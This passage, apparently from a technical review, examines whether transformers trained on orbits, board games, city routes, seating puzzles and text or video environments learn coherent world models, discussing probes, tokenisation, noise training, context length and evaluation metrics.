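With twice as many bins, the model therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Increasing the embedding size beyond about eight numbers per token made little difference.

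The law explains why fine bins need a lot of data, but it doesn't explain the original network's map. With 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, the law predicts a shortfall of about one ten-millionth, but the actual shortfall was 0.14. Each bin appeared more than a million times per coordinate on average, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the cause. In larger sine-wave runs, with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, improvement slowed markedly, so the law seems to hold only while data are scarce. Perhaps a network that can already tell the bins apart gains little from arranging them in a line. Part of the shortfall may also come from the 16% of bins beyond 42 AU, which only elongated orbits reach.

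Using fewer bins gives a better map but makes the positions less precise. With 128 bins over the same 100 AU, each bin would be 0.78 AU wide, and the Earth's orbit would span fewer than three bins.

### How much gravity fits in a bin

The bins also limit what any learner could find out about gravity from a few readings. If no force acted, a planet would move equally far in each interval. Gravity changes that, and the change from one interval to the next is about the acceleration times the square of the interval. For the Earth, the acceleration is 39.5 AU per year squared and a week is 0.0192 years, so the change is

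39.5 × 0.0192² ≈ 0.0145 AU

Gravity thus bends the Earth's path by about one bin (0.0143 AU) between weekly readings. Neptune is 30 times as far from the sun, so its acceleration is about 900 times smaller and the bend is a thousandth of a bin. The table gives the bend in bins for both intervals in the original data.

| Planet | Weekly readings | Six-month readings |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.0 | half an orbit between readings |
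| Jupiter | 0.04 | 25 |
| Neptune | 0.001 | 0.8 |

Rounding makes this worse because estimating the bend takes three readings, and their rounding errors combine to a typical error of 0.7 bins, which is most of the Earth's weekly signal. For Neptune, the readings would have to be about 30 weeks apart for the bend to reach one bin. The reply attributes the missing law to the long context, but for much of the original data, a network that receives these tokens needs a long context to detect the force at all. Exceptions include cases like Jupiter at six-month intervals.

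### Why continuous predictions drift

If positions are given as real numbers instead of bins, the network doesn't need to learn a map, since 0.99 and 1.005 are already close. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had tried this, training the network to minimise the squared error in position, and found that bins worked better. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute this to the way errors build up in a forecast.

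To forecast 50 steps, a network predicts one position, adds it to the history and repeats. Every history in training was exact, but in a forecast the history soon contains the network's own errors. For example, a planet moving in a straight line at constant speed follows the rule "next = 2 × current − previous". If one prediction is off by 0.001, applying the rule has the same effect as changing the planet's speed. The next position is off by 0.002, the one after by 0.003, and after 50 steps the error is about 0.05. If the network adds the same 0.001 error at every step, the error after 50 steps is about 1.3.

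Bins keep small errors from carrying into later predictions, because a prediction that lands in the right bin produces the same token as the true record. They also keep the planet within 50 AU. Continuous predictions have neither protection. The first continuous networks that Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained started each forecast with small errors, but often ended it with the planet in the sun or flying off to infinity.

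Their remedy is to add random noise to every past position during training while still asking for the true next position. The network then minimises

average of | next position − f(past positions + σ × noise) |²

where f is the network, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and σ sets its strength. The network learns to predict well from a history that is slightly wrong, which is what it will meet in a forecast. The most accurate forecasts came at σ = 0.1, or a tenth of the orbit's radius for a planet at distance 1. With less noise, the errors still built up, and with more, the noise hid the orbit.

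To compare the continuous networks with classifiers, which predict bins, they gave each network 50 points of an orbit, had it generate the next 50 and averaged the distance from the true positions. They chose the best number of bins for the classifiers and the best noise level σ for the continuous networks. The continuous networks had lower error at every amount of training data. Without noise, their error could be higher than that of the best classifiers when data were plentiful, which fits what Vafa, Chang and colleagues had found. The comparison slightly favoured the continuous networks, since only they were trained with noise. Shifting some past tokens by a few bins might help classifiers too.

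### Two points or a hundred

The remaining change was to shorten the context. In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends on the present position and velocity, and two recent positions give the velocity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues therefore limited the context of some networks to two points and compared them with networks that had 100. The training data were ellipses around a star at the origin, with half-lengths between 0.5 and 2 and eccentricities up to 0.8. With GM set to 1, they recorded 100 positions per orbit at time steps of 0.2, or about 12 days if the unit of distance is 1 AU and the star is our sun.

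They then used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities in the activations: the size of the force and its two components, and the ellipse's half-length, its half-width, and a vector that points along its long axis and grows with the eccentricity. The table gives the R² at the best layer.

| What the probe reads | Context of 2 | Context of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

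They call the first kind of network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. At context lengths in between, the force becomes steadily harder to read and the ellipse easier. (The caption of one plot in their appendix states the reverse, apparently because the labels are swapped.)

The Keplerian networks predict better, and the gap matters most in long forecasts. Noise is one reason. Extending a straight line through two noisy points doubles the latest error and subtracts the earlier one, which turns noise of 0.1 into a typical error of 0.22 per coordinate. By comparison, gravity bends the path by only 0.04 per step at distance 1. With a hundred points, a network can average the noise away. The two remedies, training with noise and keeping the context short, therefore conflict, because noise makes a long context more useful.

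Studies of other systems found mixed results for long contexts. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context (2026)*, a longer context lowered the error on familiar kinds of system, but the error on unfamiliar ones soon stopped falling. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos (2026)* used the logistic map, a short formula that computes each number from the one before and can behave chaotically. Transformers with a context of four numbers matched the true repeating cycles 73.7% of the time, against 24.5% with 255. According to the paper, 255 was far longer than the training sequences, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of context length.

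### The next position by force and by ellipse

A circular orbit of radius 1 shows what each method involves. With GM = 1, the planet moves through an angle of 0.2 radians per step. Its last three positions are

(0.9211, −0.3894), (0.9801, −0.1987), (1, 0)

and the next one should be (0.9801, 0.1987).

Newton's route needs only the last two. The acceleration at (1, 0) has size 1/r² = 1 and points at the star, so it is (−1, 0). The square of the step is 0.04, and

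next = 2 × current − previous + 0.04 × acceleration
= (2 − 0.9801 − 0.04, 0.1987)
= (0.9799, 0.1987)

This is off by 0.00013. Over 50 steps, the small errors add up to about 0.07.

Kepler's route starts by fitting an ellipse with the star at one focus. In general this is awkward, but with the focus at the origin, every point of the ellipse satisfies

r = p − cx − dy

Here r is the distance to the star, which one can calculate from x and y, and p, c and d are unknown constants. The eccentricity is √(c² + d²). The equation is linear in the unknowns, so three points are enough to find them:

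1 = p − 0.9211c + 0.3894d
1 = p − 0.9801c + 0.1987d
1 = p − c

The solution is p = 1 and c = d = 0, a circle of radius 1. The ellipse gives the planet's path, and Kepler's rule of equal areas gives the timing. In the last step, the line from the star to the planet swept out an area of ½ × 1² × 0.2 = 0.1. Sweeping out 0.1 again turns the line by another 0.2 radians, which puts the planet at (0.9801, 0.1987), its exact position.

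Fitting an ellipse works poorly when the history is short. If the latest reading is (1.001, 0) instead of (1, 0), the three equations give an eccentricity of 0.026 instead of 0, so the fit magnifies the error 26 times. The Newtonian method only doubles it. With a hundred points spread over three orbits, the errors largely cancel and fitting an ellipse becomes the safer method. The results for the two context lengths are therefore as expected if each network learned the method better suited to its context length.

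A trained network need not follow either method, though. Some planets in the training data pass within 0.1 of the star and travel more than halfway around it in a single step. The force at the start of such a step is a poor predictor of the planet's position at the end, so a network that predicts these steps well must compute something more than the textbook update.

### What a fixed star leaves out

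Fixing GM at 1 makes the problem much easier than the original. The force on a unit mass is then 1/r² towards the origin, so it depends only on the current position. The network doesn't have to infer anything about the star, and two positions determine the whole future orbit.

In the original data, the stars' masses varied between half and five times the sun's. If the last two positions are (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0), as before, the next x-coordinate is about 1.00 with GM = 0.5 and about 0.82 with GM = 5, so two points are not enough to predict it. A third point would show how much the path bends, and therefore the star's mass, if the readings were precise enough. But each sequence alternated between up to ten planets, so three readings of one planet could span 21 positions. The token for the time interval appeared only at the start of the sequence, so a short context would soon exclude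 it. A context of two points therefore could not have worked on the original data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that using only one time interval is a simplification.

The reply also did not repeat the original tests. Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned their network and judged its answers on new tasks, whereas the reply used probes to read quantities from activations. A force that a linear probe can read at 0.999 should be easy to learn from a few labels, but the reply did not test this, and the network may not use the force to predict the next position.

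In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) studied how transformers predict the motion of a mass on a spring, and set four criteria for saying that a network uses a particular method. The method's key quantity should be readable from the activations, and networks that encode it better should predict better. The quantity should also account for most of the variation in some layer's activations, and changing it should change the predictions as the method requires. In a warm-up task, where networks had to infer a number w from examples of y = wx, many of the larger networks encoded w. But when the researchers altered the activations to make w equal 0.5, the predictions fully matched the new value in only 4 of 25 networks.

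For the spring, the researchers compared three ways of getting from one state to the next. The matrix exponential, a 2 × 2 table of numbers that turns the current position and velocity into the next ones exactly, matched the networks best. When the researchers replaced a layer's activations with ones rebuilt from this table alone, 18 of 25 networks (72%) still predicted better than guessing the average would. With the other two methods, only 44% of networks did, and their errors were much larger. The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction.

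These networks were given histories of up to 65 steps, yet they still seem to have calculated each new state from the one before, using the history to work out the spring's frequency and the time step. A long context therefore does not always lead to curve fitting. However, the input included velocities, which made the one-step method easier than it is for orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues write in their ICML abstract that the law "is impossible to learn" without the right built-in assumptions. Their experiments support the weaker claim that, in a world with one fixed star, a short context makes the force easier to read.

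### Do the two descriptions differ in information?

They do not, since each determines the other, as noted earlier. With GM = 1, for example, a planet's distance r and speed v give the half-length a of its ellipse:

1/a = 2/r − v²

Two exact points are therefore enough to compute the ellipse, and a hundred are enough to compute the force. The scores of about 0.9 in the table show that a weighted sum of the activations gives these quantities less accurately, not that the network lacks the information to compute them.

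The labels also overlap. A planet's energy per unit of mass is −1/(2a), and its angular momentum, which measures how fast it sweeps out area, is the half-width divided by √a. A physicist using Newton's laws would compute both, since neither changes along the orbit. Finding a and the half-width in a network's activations is therefore not evidence against the network using Newtonian mechanics.

An R² of 0.9 for force may not be bad, because R² depends mostly on the largest values, and the force in these data ranges from 0.08 to 100. A network could encode the force well almost everywhere but poorly on the few closest passes, where it is strongest, and score only 0.9. Applying the same probe to the raw positions would show how much of the score doesn't depend on what the network learned.

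Which functions are simple for a network to learn depends on what its activations contain in linear form. If they contain the ellipse, the network should easily learn from a few labels which orbits are larger, and if they contain the force, it should easily learn the force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues set out to measure this inductive bias. On this reading, their network failed the force test partly because force was a complicated function of what it had stored, so the failure does not show that it lacked a coherent representation of the orbits. This reading has not been checked directly, because their probe used weighted sums of position, velocity and mass, and nobody has yet run it with functions of the ellipse.

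Liu draws a similar conclusion in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026). He argues that people predict the flight of a ball without solving equations of motion, and that several world models can work equally well when a system has only one task to learn.

### New data that would separate them

If every orbit is a perfect ellipse, a network's predictions can show which method it uses only through their pattern of errors. Predictions in worlds with other kinds of orbits could distinguish the methods more directly, but Newton's method would not predict best in all of those worlds.

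Doubling the star's mass favours Kepler. On a circular orbit of radius 1, the planet now moves 0.283 radians per step. The ellipse method finds the same circle, measures the new area per step from the past and gets the next position exactly right. A network that has learned the force for GM = 1 uses half the true acceleration and is off by 0.04 at every step. (If the ellipse network had instead learned to infer the speed from the size of the orbit, it would fail too, so the test would also reveal which version of Kepler's rules it uses.)

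With drag, Newton's force method predicts a planet's next position better than a fitted ellipse does. If drag slows the planet by 0.001 times its speed per unit of time, the orbit shrinks by about 4% over 100 steps, and an ellipse fitted to all those steps is roughly 0.02 too large by the end. The force method starts from the two latest positions, which already reflect the drag so far, so its only error is from ignoring drag during the next step, about 0.00004. A third body gives the force method a similar advantage, because it pulls the planet off any ellipse while the last two positions remain a good starting point.

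A changed force law is harder to use as a test. If gravity fell as 1/r³, any network that had learned 1/r² would compute the wrong force. The ellipse method would still work on circular orbits, which would still sweep out equal areas in equal times, but elongated orbits would no longer close into ellipses. A fairer test would fine-tune both networks on a few orbits under the new law. A force-based network would have to change one function of distance, while an ellipse-based one would need a new family of curves. Three-body orbits generally don't fit any simple family of curves, which is why Liu recommends training on more varied tasks, including chaotic systems.

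He also advises against a hard limit on context, because tasks such as video generation need long-range consistency. He would rather restrict some attention heads to local context and leave the others unrestricted. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss? (2026)*, a study of video models, points to a related problem. Five of its six pretrained models reproduced the physical behaviour at all three levels of its tests when they had two seconds of history. But to apply a learned law, a model also needs the right starting state, which it can lose when it generates video window by window.

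### Keeping the bins and the long context

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and the context of 999 positions but changed the training. They trained transformers on 100,000 systems with one planet each. Some of the transformers had an extra output trained to predict the planet's angular momentum, which was not used in the forecasts. Over five training runs, this cut the average squared error of 128-step forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU, with an improvement in every run. A control whose extra target changes along the orbit did worse on average but had the lower error in two of the five runs. The evidence for angular momentum in particular is therefore modest, but long forecasts evidently can improve a great deal without changing the bins or the context length.

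They also tested transfer, which the reply did not. They fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels from an orbit, then scored the direction of the forces it predicted for the rest, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Across the solar system's eight planets and two time intervals, the plain network averaged 0.34 and the best version averaged 0.54. The best version predicted positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own activations for a planet would change from one reading to the next. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41.

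These figures come from a single pre-training run, and even the better one is low. The direction of the force does not depend on either mass or on how gravity weakens with distance. The input includes the positions of both the planet and the star, and an arrow pointing from the planet to the star would score 1.

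## What each kind of world can show, and how far it carries to large models

An illegal chess move is an error no matter how one describes the board. A poor force prediction is harder to interpret, because it may come from rounded positions, a mass that can't be determined from the orbit, or a network that never learned the force law. The table compares the worlds on six points that affect how a result can be interpreted.

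| | Five-position line | Manhattan | Othello and chess | Orbits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 5 | about 21 million pairs of location and destination | under 10³⁰ arrangements of discs in Othello, more positions in chess | infinitely many |
| What the next token reveals | whether the walker is at an end, and which | the exits from the current intersection | part of the board | the next position, to within a bin |
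| Descriptions of the state | one, apart from names | one, apart from names | one, apart from names | several, which disagree about distance |
| Exact check | every short history | any route, but not all routes | any game, but not all games | only within a tolerance |
| What tokenisation adds | almost nothing | the network must learn where each intersection is | the network must learn which squares are neighbours | the network must learn the order of the bins, and rounding hides small effects |
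| Training data | 10 million tokens | 120 million to 4.7 billion tokens | up to 20 million games | 20 billion tokens, read 25 times |

### What lies behind the table

The more states a world has, the less thoroughly anyone can test a network on it. On the line, 100 labelled histories cover every position many times, while most possible Othello boards have never come up in any game. The Manhattan figure overstates the difficulty, because each sequence begins with the destination and the network only has to determine its current location, one of 4,580. In chess, the full state includes more than the arrangement of pieces. For example, a player may castle only if the king and rook have not moved, so two games can reach the same arrangement with different castling rights. Balogh and Jelasity's probes sort each square into 13 classes (six kinds of piece in two colours, or empty), so they do not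 cover castling rights.

Pre-training rewards a network only for predicting the next token, so it matters how much that token reveals about the state. In the long run, a random walker on the line spends 2/13 of its time at each end and 3/13 at each middle position. Identifying its position takes about 2.3 bits on average, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The list of legal next tokens supplies about 1.2 of those bits. In Manhattan, streets leave in eight compass directions and no intersection has more than four exits, so there are at most 162 different lists of exits, and each list fits at least 28 intersections on average. The exact state still matters for later tokens, but a transformer can go back to the whole history at every step, so it need only compute what the current prediction requires.

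In the finite worlds, the rules determine which histories lead to the same state, so a test that only checks whether two states are equal gives the same result however the states are labelled. Tests on orbits need a measure of distance instead, and distance depends on how the orbit is described. Suppose two planets are at the same position, at distance 1 from a star with GM = 1, and move in the same direction at speeds 1.3 and 1.4. They are close when described by position and velocity, but the half-lengths of their elliptical orbits are about 3.2 and 25. A network that generalises smoothly in one of these descriptions will look erratic in the other.

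Exact checks become harder in the same order. On the line, a researcher could run a network on all 14,411 histories of ten calls. In Manhattan and the board games, a program can check any single history, but there are too many to check them all. For orbits, Kepler's equation gives the true position, but every prediction is slightly off, so the researcher has to decide how much error is acceptable.

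Tokenisation can make a world harder to learn than its rules alone would. The line needs only three tokens, and a network can learn their effects almost at once. Othello's 60 tokens are arbitrary labels that don't show where the squares are on the board, though a network can recover the layout from the games. Dividing each coordinate of the orbit data into 7,000 bins also removes information, because gravity often bends a path by less than one bin between readings. In chess, writing a move as two squares makes the network easier to test.

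Experiments that take more compute are harder to repeat. The orbit network of Vafa, Chang and colleagues processed 2,000 times as many tokens per pass as their line networks. Liu, Ash and colleagues were able to do 20 training runs for each setting of their small automata, which showed them how much results varied between runs. When a network takes so much compute that it is trained only once, it is hard to tell a general tendency from a chance result of that run.

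### Conclusions that each world supports

The worlds that are easiest to analyse are also the easiest to solve with a shortcut. Position on the line is a simple sum, so a network that tracked it perfectly might only be counting, and might not be able to handle walls or flipped discs. The experiments support the conclusion that a network can predict a legal move every time and still, after fine-tuning, treat histories that end at the same position differently, but not that transformers are unable to track a position.

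Manhattan has no such formula, but its street map is still small enough to draw. The taxi study shows that a model can find valid routes between new pairs of intersections and yet fail after one forced turn. The map reconstructed from the model's routes includes impossible streets, but this does not show that the model itself contains them. A model with a correct map could produce a similar drawing through errors in tracking its position.

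Board games have rich hidden states. No short formula gives the colours of the discs on an Othello board, so a network whose activations encode them must have done substantial computation. The Othello experiments therefore support the claim that training on move lists alone can produce a record of the board that the network uses. They leave open whether that record is right after every legal history, because legal moves depend on only part of the board. The chess experiments show that networks that play accurately can still break the rules in demanding tests. They don't rule out that these networks use a representation of the board in their middle layers.

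Of the three kinds of world, orbits are the closest to scientific use, because the data are measurements and a scientist would want quantities, such as forces, that the measurements do not contain. The results support the claim that a network can forecast orbits accurately and still fail to predict forces after training on a few force labels. They do not establish that the network has learned a false law of gravity, because it could predict the same orbits well using either ellipses or forces.

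### Random and purposeful training data

Three of the studies compared networks trained on random behaviour with networks trained on purposeful behaviour. Their results disagree.

| World | More robust network | Other differences between the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | random walks | 39 times as many tokens as shortest paths, 2.8 times as many as noisy shortest paths |
| Othello | random games | nearly 180 times as many games as championship play |
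| Chess | human games, against most opponents | 16 million human games and 10 million random ones, with different typical lengths |

The argument for random data is that it is hard to tell an illegal move from a merely bad one in purposeful data, because both are rare. Games between good chess players almost never include a bishop moving sideways, which is illegal, or a queen given away for nothing, which is legal but bad. Likewise, a record of shortest routes contains no turns into streets that don't exist and no pointless loops around the block.

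A network's training penalty may barely rise when it treats an illegal move as possible. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next move. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, all equally likely in random games, and the network treats one illegal move as equally likely too. It spreads its probability over 31 moves instead of 30, so the average penalty rises by ln(31/30), or about 0.03. In games where players try to win, they might choose a certain legal blunder once in 10,000 such positions. If the network gives an illegal move the same probability as that blunder, the average penalty rises by only about 0.0001, so the pressure to correct the error is about 300 times weaker than in random games.

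This explains why random data should teach more of the rules, but the comparisons in Manhattan and Othello do not isolate the effect of randomness, because there was also more random data. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity compared datasets of equal size, training one network on 500,000 random games and another on 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection. The two networks were almost equally accurate in ordinary play. The share of games in which each network failed depended on the opponent.

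| Opponent's moves | 500,000 random | 500,000 Millionbase | 10 million random | 16 million Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chosen at random | 95.4% | 82.3% | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| ranked highest by the network itself | 41.9% | 51.3% | 17.2% | 28.7% |

The networks trained on purposeful play do better against random moves but worse against the moves they rank highest. False endings account for most of the Lichess network's failures against its highest-ranked moves, and its short games help it against a random opponent.

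Random openings make the Lichess network much less reliable, but it still does better against the strongest opponent than the network trained on 10 million random games. That opponent beat the Lichess network in 86.4% of games after 60 random opening moves, and beat the other network in 97.2% of games that started from familiar openings. The different starting points make the comparison uneven, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that random training data always produce the sounder network.

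The compression and distinction tests also favour random data, while the soundness test favours purposeful data. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of tokens, end every game by the rules, and report both kinds of score. Based on the penalty calculation, I expect random data to score higher on the list of legal moves and purposeful data to score higher on soundness in familiar positions, but no study has yet run that comparison.

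### Seating puzzles

Each of these networks learned a single world from scratch. To test large language models, which learn from text about almost everything, Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied their metrics to seating puzzles. Three people sit in three seats, and each statement narrows down who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements that are still possible, and a statement is valid if it leaves at least one arrangement possible.

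For example, "B is in seat 2" leaves two arrangements, with A and C at the ends in either order. "A is two seats away from C" leaves the same two, so both statements lead to the same state. After either one, "A is in seat 1" is valid and "A is in seat 2" is not. A model that tracks the possible arrangements should give the same answers after both.

The researchers first measured how often each model solved puzzles whose statements allow only one arrangement. They then measured compression and distinction on 100 samples.

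| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed the compression test only 21% of the time. (The paper's text puts every model at or below 0.40 on compression, which contradicts its own figure of 0.53 for the larger Qwen model.)

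GPT-4 could get this low score while answering most questions correctly. The researchers tested each pair of histories with five further statements, and the pair failed if GPT-4's answers disagreed on even one. If disagreements were independent, a rate of 27% per statement would give a score of 0.21. An error rate of about 16% per answer would produce that many disagreements, and that is still a high error rate for a puzzle with six possible arrangements.

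The two tests also require different skills. A fully specified puzzle has one answer, while the compression test requires a model to track several possible arrangements and judge whether a statement fits at least one of them. A model that sometimes took "valid" to mean "must be true" instead of "could be true" would do well on the puzzles and badly on the compression test. Some disagreements may also come from chance, because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering and may reason differently each time. Asking the same question twice after the same history would measure this.

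### Forces without fine-tuning

In 2025, Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave a version of their force test to the large language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their definition of a learner includes a language model given labelled examples in its prompt, so the test needs no fine-tuning. None of the three models' predictions followed Newton's law. The sample was small, so the result shows that large language models can fail this way, but not how often they do.

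These models have certainly read Newton's law, so they did not fail because they lacked the formula. They may not have recognised the numbers as gravitational forces, or they may have recognised them but made arithmetic mistakes. Telling a model what the numbers are would help to separate these explanations. A prompt that includes a known force from the same orbit also makes the task fairer than the orbit network's, because the model does not have to recall that force from its weights.

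Both tests used large language models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores are poor evidence about current models.

### Text worlds

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as simulators of five text environments, including household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). A model receives the history and an action, and must predict the environment's response exactly. The researchers prompted large models with three examples and fine-tuned smaller ones on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

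| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 |

The fine-tuned model is far smaller than the prompted ones, so training on the environment mattered more here than size. But exact matching exaggerates the gap, because a prompted model can describe the state correctly in words that differ from the reference answer. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this for TextWorld, where several descriptions fit the same state.

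AI agents also acted inside the fine-tuned simulator, and the same actions were then replayed in the real environment. Averaged over seven agents, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as the agents' direct attempts in the real environment for ALFWorld, 92% for TextWorld, 91% for SciWorld and 67% for WebShop. The simulator's accuracy in SciWorld is 98.6% per step, so about a third of 30-step sequences would contain an error if errors were independent. The 91% ratio therefore suggests that many errors do not affect whether the task succeeds.

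This makes the ratio a forgiving test, much like checking whether a route is valid. The ratio can even exceed 1. Some large failures are also lost in the average. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task inside the simulator, but only 69% of those action sequences worked in the real game, where it normally succeeds 97% of the time. The simulator had accepted actions that the real game would not reward. The experiment did not compare pairs of histories that reach the same state, so these figures cannot show whether the simulator treats such histories alike.

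Training data mattered here too. Li, Wang and colleagues kept both failed and successful attempts so that the simulator would learn what happens after bad actions. The resulting data is a compromise between random and purposeful, since the agent has a goal but often makes mistakes.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) covers a simpler world, in which ChatGPT had to track the state of a set of boxes through a series of changes. Its accuracy fell as the changes accumulated. The boxes' contents also became more complicated over time, but a further test with a different starting description indicated that this alone did not explain the fall. More examples in the prompt helped only for a limited number of changes. ChatGPT has run on many models, so this result is a weak guide to current systems.

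### Rare rules in video

Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, studied what happens when the evidence a model is given conflicts with what was common in its training. Their benchmark, TailWorld, simulates collisions between a disc and a movable pillar, and has a three-dimensional version with a sphere and a cylinder. How the objects rebound depends on their bounciness and relative mass, neither of which is visible.

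A model first watches a demonstration that includes a collision. It then sees the first half-second of a new scene under the same rule, before anything collides, and predicts the next five seconds. For each scene, the researchers compute two futures, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a rule that was common in training. Both futures share the same opening half-second, so the model can work out which one to predict only from the demonstration. In the most unequal training set, the common rule makes up 80% of the samples and rare rules 5%.

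In the paper's illustrated example, the method MaNGO predicts a path closer to the common rule than to the rule it was just shown. Two large pretrained video models, Cosmos-Predict2.5 and Wan2.2, had the largest position errors of all the methods, but they were not trained on these scenes, and a large error does not show that a prediction is biased toward the common rule. The evidence for that bias is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests.

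The researchers' own method, RIFT, makes the conflict explicit. It describes the current rule by a list of numbers z and predicts the next positions p as

next p = 2 × current p − previous p + b + A z

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, as in the Newtonian update for orbits. The network computes the corrections b and A from the current scene, and z stays fixed throughout. To choose z, RIFT compares rules from training by how well they explain the demonstration. With E for the cost of an explanation and n for how often a rule appeared in training, it picks a rare rule over a common one when

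E(common) − E(rare) > τ ln( n(common) / n(rare) )

The setting τ controls how much a rule's frequency matters. With τ = 0, frequency has no effect. If the common rule appeared 16 times as often as the rare one, the rare one needs an advantage of 2.77τ. RIFT's average position error was 0.090 metres in two dimensions, about half that of the next best method.

If the demonstration is too short to identify the rule, the common rule is the best guess. Relying on it is a mistake only when the demonstration is long enough to identify the rule, so the researchers vary the demonstration's length separately from the training frequencies. The same reasoning applies to the taxi model trained on shortest routes when a detour breaks the usual pattern.

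### Do small worlds mislead about large models?

Small-world results may not extend to large models, partly because the training data differ. Othello-GPT had to work out the game from lists of arbitrary tokens, while a large language model has probably read the rules of Othello, discussions of strategy and annotated games. The small networks also trained on only one task, whereas a model that has to explain, summarise and answer questions about a game may need to track squares that do not affect the legal moves. Large models can also learn from examples in a prompt, but the small ones usually needed fine-tuning, which can damage or bypass what a network has learned.

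Large models are harder to study directly because nobody has a complete ground truth for them. Researchers rarely know everything in the training data, so they cannot rule out that a model has seen a puzzle before. They also may not have access to the model's probabilities. For their seating puzzles, Vafa, Chen and colleagues had to replace their usual metrics with prompts. They tried five continuations instead of 30 and left out distinction precision because it was too expensive to estimate. When a large model fails such a test, the cause may be the wording of the prompt, an error in the model's written reasoning or an inaccurate representation of the state.

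Whether a result from a small world applies to large models depends on the kind of claim. The Connect-4 example proves that near-perfect next-token scores can coexist with a poor record of the state in a predictor of any size. The finding that training on moves can produce a usable representation of the board also holds as an example of what is possible. But one transformer's compression score of 0.50 on the Manhattan task cannot be used to estimate the score of a model a thousand times larger with different training.

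An intermediate experiment would fine-tune a large pretrained model with public weights on the Manhattan walks and compare it with a network of the same design trained from scratch on the same walks. The public weights would provide the probabilities needed to compute the metrics, and the street map would provide the ground truth. If pre-training on text improved compression, this would be direct evidence that results from small networks trained from scratch underestimate what large models learn about such a world.

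### What the findings allow one to say about understanding

Philosophers have begun to ask which abilities such experiments show. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) argues that using a representation and acquiring a new one are different abilities, and that evidence for one is not enough to establish the other.

Her argument uses two systems with the same correct map of six locations and the same procedure for finding routes. Each can answer every question about the map, including new ones. Both then receive reports about a different set of connections, covering all 15 possible pairs of locations. One system builds a new map from the reports, and the other keeps using the old one. No test on the original map could have revealed this difference.

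The distinction helps explain why the Othello results seem to conflict. A network can do well on interventions and legal-move tests, which examine how it uses the board it already represents, and still do badly on the inductive bias probe, which examines how it learns something new from labelled examples. Wu also insists on specifying which system has an ability, because a network together with a training procedure can learn things that the same network with fixed weights cannot. A probe score therefore measures the network and its fine-tuning method together. Her example shows only that it is possible to have one of the two abilities without the other, not that this happens in any actual network.

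*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes a standard for understanding that a network can meet to varying degrees. A system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the target, supports reliable predictions, and is more compact than a list of cases. The walker's lookup table would fail the compactness condition, while Othello-GPT's many local rules could count as partial understanding. Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that deep learning systems often reach this kind of understanding, but in fragments that do not match the target's natural variables, with few general principles to unite them.

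Freeborn does not extend this conclusion to large language models. He argues that whether such a model understands language, and whether that gives it an understanding of the world that language describes, are separate questions that need different evidence. GPT-4's inconsistent answers in the seating puzzles could come from misreading a statement or from losing track of the possible arrangements. Posing the same puzzles in a simple symbolic notation, after checking that the model reads each symbol correctly, would help to distinguish these two causes.
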